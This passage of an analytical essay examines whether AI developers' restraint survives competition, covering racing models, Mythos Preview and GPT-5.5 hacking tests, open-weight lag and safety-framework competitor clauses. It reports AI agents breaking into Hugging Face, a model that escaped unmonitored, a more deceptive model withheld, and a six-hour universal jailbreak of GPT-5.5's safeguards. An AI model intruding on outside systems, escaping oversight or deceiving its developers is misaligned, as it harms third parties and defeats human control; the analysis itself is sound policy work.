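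| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, no team knows any capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| e = 1, every team knows all capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, no team knows any capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, as you would expect. Less obviously, so does information. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. (Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting.)

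In a further calculation with this model, one of the two teams in the first row, which both choose a safety level of 0.5, secretly switches to complete safety. It then wins only one race in eight, so the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. Its own chance of winning safely halves, from 25% to 12.5%.

Suppose the other team knows about the switch and believes it will last. It can now win while taking fewer risks, so its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team wins safely a third of the time, more often than when it was racing. Restraint that rivals can see and trust may therefore be worth far more than the same restraint in secret. But the careful team would then gain by quietly lowering its precautions, so the rival has good reason not to trust it.

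This analysis assumes a single race in which only the winner's precautions matter. Developers today release new models every few weeks and sell them side by side, so the analysis fits a contest for one decisive system much better than it fits the case of Mythos Preview.

### A second supplier or a second hazard

A criminal who wants to break into a company needs only one AI model that will help, so a rival's product is a substitute for one that a developer withholds. The timing model therefore applies almost directly to misuse.

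Withholding a model can still reduce misuse when every competing product has safeguards. For example, if each of three models has a working jailbreak available on 10% of days, and their weaknesses are unrelated, an attacker can use at least one of them on 27% of days. If one developer withdraws its model, that falls to 19%. Withholding a model achieves very little once somebody sells or publishes an equivalent without safeguards.

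Misalignment works differently because it can cause harm without anyone seeking it out. A system that might attack other people's computers without being told to adds some risk wherever it runs, even if a rival's system has a similar flaw. Suppose four developers each deploy a system with an independent 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 7.8%. If one developer withholds its system and the other three still deploy theirs, the chance falls to 5.9%.

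This calculation assumes that customers of the withheld system don't use another one instead. If they switch to a competitor, its system gets more use and has more chances to go wrong. If the competitor's system is three times as risky per customer, withholding the safer one lowers the total risk only if fewer than a third of its customers switch. If the competitor's system is no riskier, withholding can't raise the total risk, and each customer who doesn't switch lowers it.

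By cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI probably prevented most of the extra risk the model would have posed to outsiders, even though several competitors were selling powerful agents. Customers had little need to switch to a competitor because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered less deceptive.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over concerns about misuse, so a rival's product should matter most in this case. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of the model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous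 model, had scored 52.4%.

The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

Later tests were more favourable to Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes results from a newer version of the model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a separate comparison by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, with the companies' outer safeguards turned off.

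| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI's company network, first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI's company network, newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's industrial control system, newer Mythos version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| CAISI's test of writing browser exploits | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CAISI's hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% |

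Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better at attacking the company network. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would still occur more than a third of the time. The models differed more clearly at writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most. GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at isolated tasks and probably somewhat worse at building complete attacks.

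Schneier (2026) stressed in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. However, the scores measure what the models can do, while OpenAI meant only verified defenders to use GPT-5.5 for writing exploits.

So from day 16, programmers had a good substitute for Mythos Preview for everyday work. Security teams outside Anthropic's partner scheme had one too, if OpenAI approved them. Attackers had a substitute only if they could pass as defenders or get around the safeguards.

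The British testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got around OpenAI's safeguards on every malicious request the company had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version. Six hours is not long for a skilled team, but the safeguards may still hinder less skilled attackers, especially if OpenAI bans accounts that try to get around them. The release of GPT-5.5 therefore removed much, but not all, of the value of restricting Mythos Preview.

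### Could small open models do the same?

A more radical objection is that the capability was already freely available when Anthropic announced it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this for AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws. He isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and explained some of its context, such as which values came from the network. He then asked eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, to look for security problems.

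All eight models found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI had delayed in 2025, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Fort concluded that the expertise and software around a model matter more than the model. AISLE sells that expertise and software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

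A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each, and all six found the flaw in the original code every time. But four of them usually flagged the repaired code as well, and only gpt-oss-120b judged both versions correctly in every run. A model that flags all code as dangerous will catch every real flaw, but it will also produce too many false reports for people to check.

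Fort acknowledged the main limitation of his tests, which is that somebody had already located the vulnerable code. He wrote that the tests didn't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. When he asked the models how to fit a large attack into a small space, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting it across 15 requests. Several proposed other approaches, which he didn't test.

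Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeated the experiment but gave the models less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts at each of the two flaws. A model named the right function as its main finding and got part of the explanation right in only 3 of the 80 runs, and none of the runs produced a complete answer. When Semgrep supplied only the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified the FreeBSD problem and part of the mechanism in all eight attempts.

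Semgrep's test probably understates what the models it tested can do. They got a simple prompt, whereas Mythos Preview had worked as an agent that could run programs and test its guesses. Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview under the same conditions as the other models. It also chose its open models poorly. One was a version of DeepSeek R1 from May 2025. The better one, Qwen 3.6 Plus, wasn't open according to Epoch AI's data, which lists it as available through an API.

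The two tests suggest that in April 2026 cheap models could often explain a flaw once it was pointed out to them, but were bad at finding it in a larger body of code. They could not replace Mythos Preview's search. However, attackers often know where to look. When a software project publishes a fix, it shows which lines were wrong, and an attacker can give those lines to a free model. Fort's set-up is therefore fairly realistic for attacks on people who haven't yet installed an update, though not for discovering new flaws.

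### How far behind are open models now?

Withholding a capability can work only until open models match it, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary a lot.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with the earliest closed model that did about as well. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, equalled Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on separate security tasks. On simulated networks, it equalled only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for hacking and for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first closed model with the same score on an index of general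 ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Estimates from public tests may therefore understate the gap. All of these figures also compare open models with closed models that were on sale or that testers could use, and companies may have had stronger models that they kept internal.

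It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its figures suggest the gap has shrunk. But AISI warned that open developers might not be able to repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October could mean that they were struggling to do so.

A model that is months behind can still appeal to attackers because it is cheap. At advertised prices, one long attack on the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

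### When the head start ended

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published its weights on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards it did have between 64% and 100% of the time.

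Anthropic had an interest in presenting its rival's model as dangerous, but other evidence partly supports the comparison. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the exploit-writing test, and CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2. The set-ups differed, and Z.ai's score for the older GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, so the true gap may be wider. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, which, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release, would put the model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. It seems safest to say that attackers got a model approaching Mythos Preview's capability after about five months.

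Anthropic's restraint accounts for only part of those 143 days. For the first 16, its decision to withhold was the main thing keeping such skills from the public. For the next 47, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 mattered just as much. For the remaining 80, the public could use strong models from both companies, and the protection came from safeguards on those models and from the slower progress of open models. In the timing model, the first rival shipped on day 16 but held back the most dangerous part of the capability, so the delay continued for attackers who couldn't bypass the safeguards.

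The head start helped some software maintainers more than others. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, while volunteers who maintain open-source code had fixed few of theirs by late May. A head start also can't help with flaws that defenders reveal later. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers will need to get fixes to users faster, however long developers keep the next dangerous model private.

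Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted in the article replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is convincing for a technology company with its own security staff, but most hospitals are not in that position.

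### Warning governments and setting an example

Restraint can also give officials time to learn about a dangerous capability before the public can use it. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview early and wrote that the jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to prepare. But GPT-5.5 was already on sale when the institute reported on it. Governments learned mainly from the tests, which Anthropic could have shared without withholding the model. Withholding it meant officials were warned before its release, which helps only if they act on the warning.

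The White House drew up its framework for testing advanced models within months. The Next Web reported in August that the framework provided for reviews of certain closed models but apparently did not cover open-weight ones. If so, it left out the kind of release that ended Mythos Preview's head start.

A careful developer may also persuade others to copy it. Some companies followed the example OpenAI set with GPT-2. More recently, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first. The company said that the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the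 first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai's approach closely resembled Anthropic's, though nothing proves that Z.ai was imitating it. Z.ai's precautions were much weaker. It waited two weeks, and the safeguards it added were easy to bypass even before anyone altered the weights. Two months later, Moonshot made a more substantial change to its own model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material, but the model remained very good at hacking.

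Bostrom and colleagues mention a norm of this kind among scientific journals, which agreed after two controversial studies to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Such a norm solves the unilateralist's problem only if everyone able to act follows it. Z.ai went ahead with its release after a brief delay, but the delay suggests that developers far from California now feel some need to explain a risky release, which is useful.

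### What the careful developer gives up

The usual argument against holding back alone is that customers, money and influence will go to companies that care less about safety. In the racing model, the team that secretly chose complete safety lost seven races out of eight. Voice cloning is the closest real example, because OpenAI's strict conditions applied to almost none of the cloning people did.

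Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for nine weeks without losing its competitive position, perhaps because it had a lead and never stopped selling other models. It released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so its customers kept getting improvements. On December 3, 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public closed model on the index Raschka used.

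A longer or broader pause would be a harder test, and no leading developer has tried one. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how soon a competitor could catch up. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model matched what the best closed model had scored 64 days earlier. A leading company that had stopped improving its public models after reaching that score would have faced a free competitor about two months later.

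## Do written promises to hold back survive competition?

No leading developer has paused for long while its rivals carried on, but several have promised in writing to stop if their models become too capable for their safeguards. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment but allowed the developer to change the policy later.

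A promise to hold back is easy to keep until a competitor gets close. The companies knew this when they wrote their policies, and they included provisions for what they would do if a rival didn't hold back.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI wrote a detailed one into its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists four conditions:

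- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that this would add little to the overall risk, because attackers can already use the rival's product. The weaker the rival's safeguards are, the easier it becomes for OpenAI to justify lowering its requirements. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective keeps companies from undercutting one another, but it lets the least careful developer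 set the minimum.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". None of the four conditions applies to that decision, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much the baseline risk influenced it.

Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't promise to confirm what rivals were doing or to announce a change.

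No developer seems to have invoked a competitor clause. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't, because it promised to announce it if it did, but weaker evidence that Google hasn't.

OpenAI has probably had the opportunity to use the clause. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview and had weak safeguards. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on much less evidence, so GLM-5.3 would very likely count as High too. Yet OpenAI hasn't so far announced any loosening in response. It may have thought the clause's other conditions were too hard to meet, or it may not have wanted to look careless a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

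### Anthropic drops the lone pause

Anthropic originally made the stronger promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. By October 2024, it had added its own competitor clause in a footnote.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause alone, which in Carlsmith's terms would be dropping out of the race. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development, or burning a lead in Carlsmith's terms, if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

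| Policy | When rivals' behaviour matters | What the developer promises in that case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | To meet the four conditions before loosening anything |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
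| Anthropic, February 2026 | From the start, for the strictest measures | To publish regular reports on the risks of its models |

Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence other developers.

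Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when people join the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

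Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when rivals are close, because a company with a big lead can wait without falling behind. Dropping the promise because rivals are close removes it in the one situation where it might have changed what the company did. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

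Much depends on whether Anthropic makes AI safer by staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. If even a well-run company can't control the models it is about to build, staying in the race adds another dangerous developer.

Anthropic's reasoning seems right about a pause of a year or more, which could leave the company with little influence, but it is much less convincing about a pause of two or three months. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for nine weeks and kept its place in the market. It could have promised to pause alone for a limited time and then reconsider, which would have avoided most of the danger it described. But a company that has privately decided it wouldn't keep a promise does better to withdraw it, since governments might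 otherwise rely on the promise.

### August 2026

Both approaches were tested six months later. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under the rule for Critical models and wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic had meanwhile published a 186-page risk report in which, according to Axios, it argued that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the report's safeguards.

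OpenAI, which had the firmer rule, paused, while the company that had dropped its rule concluded that it didn't need to. This fits the critics' view, but it is only one comparison, and the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI a reason to pause that was unrelated to its framework.

Anthropic's safeguards might also have been better. But its models had broken into outside organisations too, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, so the report's conclusion looks too strong.

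Amodei sounded less confident a month after the report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Hugging Face attack had helped convince him that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He still opposed a halt to training, so he didn't strictly contradict the August report. But his company had stressed in August that it had enough time to make models safe, and he was now arguing for more.

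A rule based on capability thresholds can fail if a company underestimates its model, because the company won't take the promised steps if it thinks the model is below the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model.

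### The rewritten framework

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would change the framework it had just applied. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds OpenAI had only imagined at the time.

The rewrite was already late by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It described the safeguards for High models in an appendix but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical on September 1 under the old framework, so it had to work out what a Critical model needed while Astra was waiting to go on sale.

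OpenAI had changed its limits before as its models improved. Fortune (2025) noted that the April 2025 framework ended an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new framework clearly better than the old one, but "underspecified". The framework's sections on safeguards didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so AI Lab Watch thought it wasn't much of a commitment.

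A company can have good reasons to rewrite its safety policy. The 2023 rules barely covered models that misbehave inside the company, and a policy that nobody could update would soon be useless. But the company usually learns that a rule is out of date at about the same time as it learns how much the rule will set it back, so its reasons for a change are hard to judge.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new framework by early December. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", but it did publish guidelines. It wants structured evidence about risk before starting or continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

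A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how this is meant to work. A second team writes a report looking for holes in the evidence. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review that report, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Auditors also get enough access to check the evidence.

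The automatic pause is the most useful of these safeguards against competitive pressure, because it happens without staff having to choose a delay. The vetoes should help too, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and has a stake in its success.

The law has begun to give safety frameworks some force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to publish any changes with a justification within 30 days. These rules make it harder to break a promise quietly, but a company can still withdraw the promise first by changing its framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the requirements of California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work.

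### Attempts to bind everyone

If companies press ahead mainly because their competitors do, an agreement covering all of them should help. On July 28, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, gave this idea its name. Axios reported that all the leading companies had signed on by mid-August.

"Pacing" is milder than "pausing", which helps explain why the companies could all accept it. Amodei defines it as taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm this, without stopping training or technical progress. A company can agree with that and still believe it is already taking adequate time. The signatures show that the companies accept the aim, but they provide no way to check what a company does.

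In September, Amodei proposed that each company give a team of outsiders, for instance from METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with such evaluators.

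Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a general slowdown, which would have suited the company well. That is a good reason to have somebody else choose the evaluators and set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

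The companies may also be unable to arrange a slowdown on their own. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to delay products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring.

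The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29, supplied some of that support. It is voluntary, and Amodei describes it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

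On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published further proposals. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

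OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model reaches a step, and it has published its own scores. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks OpenAI clearly wants Anthropic to publish its scores too. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

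Perplexity also measures only a model's capability. In the racing model described earlier, a team that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions. Publishing capability scores without equally good evidence about safeguards could therefore make the competition worse.

On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement between countries called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could reach developers that the Accord leaves out.

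| Attempt | Who it covers | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The leading companies that signed | No inspection |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic so far | Outsiders with access similar to an employee's |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Outside auditors, with standards to follow |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Any developer that agrees | Published test scores; no agreed safety test yet |
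| Manchester Compact | Countries that agree | Independent checks, still to be negotiated |

### Proof that the other side has held back

A simple example shows why checking matters so much. Suppose two companies decide each month whether to hold back. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one holds back, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. In any single month, a company gains more by going ahead, whatever its rival does, so a company that promises unconditionally to hold back invites its rival to take advantage.

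Now suppose each company holds back only until it learns that the other has stopped doing so. A company that cheats gains an extra 1 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 2 a month compared with keeping the agreement. If the rival finds out after two months, one month of open competition cancels the gain. If the rival finds out after a year, cancelling the gain takes six months. If the cheat can build a decisive lead within that year, the punishment may come too late to matter. A conditional promise is therefore stable only if companies can detect cheating early enough for the punishment to outweigh the gain.

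Broken promises are easiest to detect when they concern releases, because a product on sale is public. Safeguards are harder to check because outsiders have to attack them to learn how good they are, and training and internal use are the hardest. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had broken into another company, so its competitors had little chance of knowing what was happening in its research systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the strength of the companies' efforts would depend partly on how hard it is to verify alignment even internally.

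False accusations can also end an agreement. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance per quarter of being falsely accused of cheating, an agreement that ends at the first accusation has only about a 36% chance of lasting a year. OpenAI's promise to rigorously confirm a rival's behaviour before loosening anything is valuable for this reason, and Google's clause would be better with a similar promise.

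Conditional promises may be the only kind that companies will keep when holding back is expensive. They currently work as loopholes because the company that would benefit from loosening its rules also decides whether a rival's actions justify doing so. If evaluators inside every company reported to all the others, or to a government, the same clauses could hold the companies to one another's standard.

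A developer can make an unconditional promise if keeping it would put the developer at little disadvantage. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he mentions elsewhere in the essay. If Anthropic trained such a model every 60 days, its researchers would be without the newest one for just under a quarter of the time, and they could use the previous one in the meantime. A 60-day wait would always keep them one model behind, and Anthropic hasn't promised to do that unilaterally.

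Companies also have to decide which rivals their promises depend on. If an American developer will hold back only while every capable developer does, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot can each release it from its promise at any time by going ahead. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not on inspecting each other's laboratories. A company could instead consider only rivals close enough to overtake it. The leading closed models were several months ahead of open ones at hacking in 2026, so the companies that signed the Accord could hold one another to a wait of a month or two without China's agreement.
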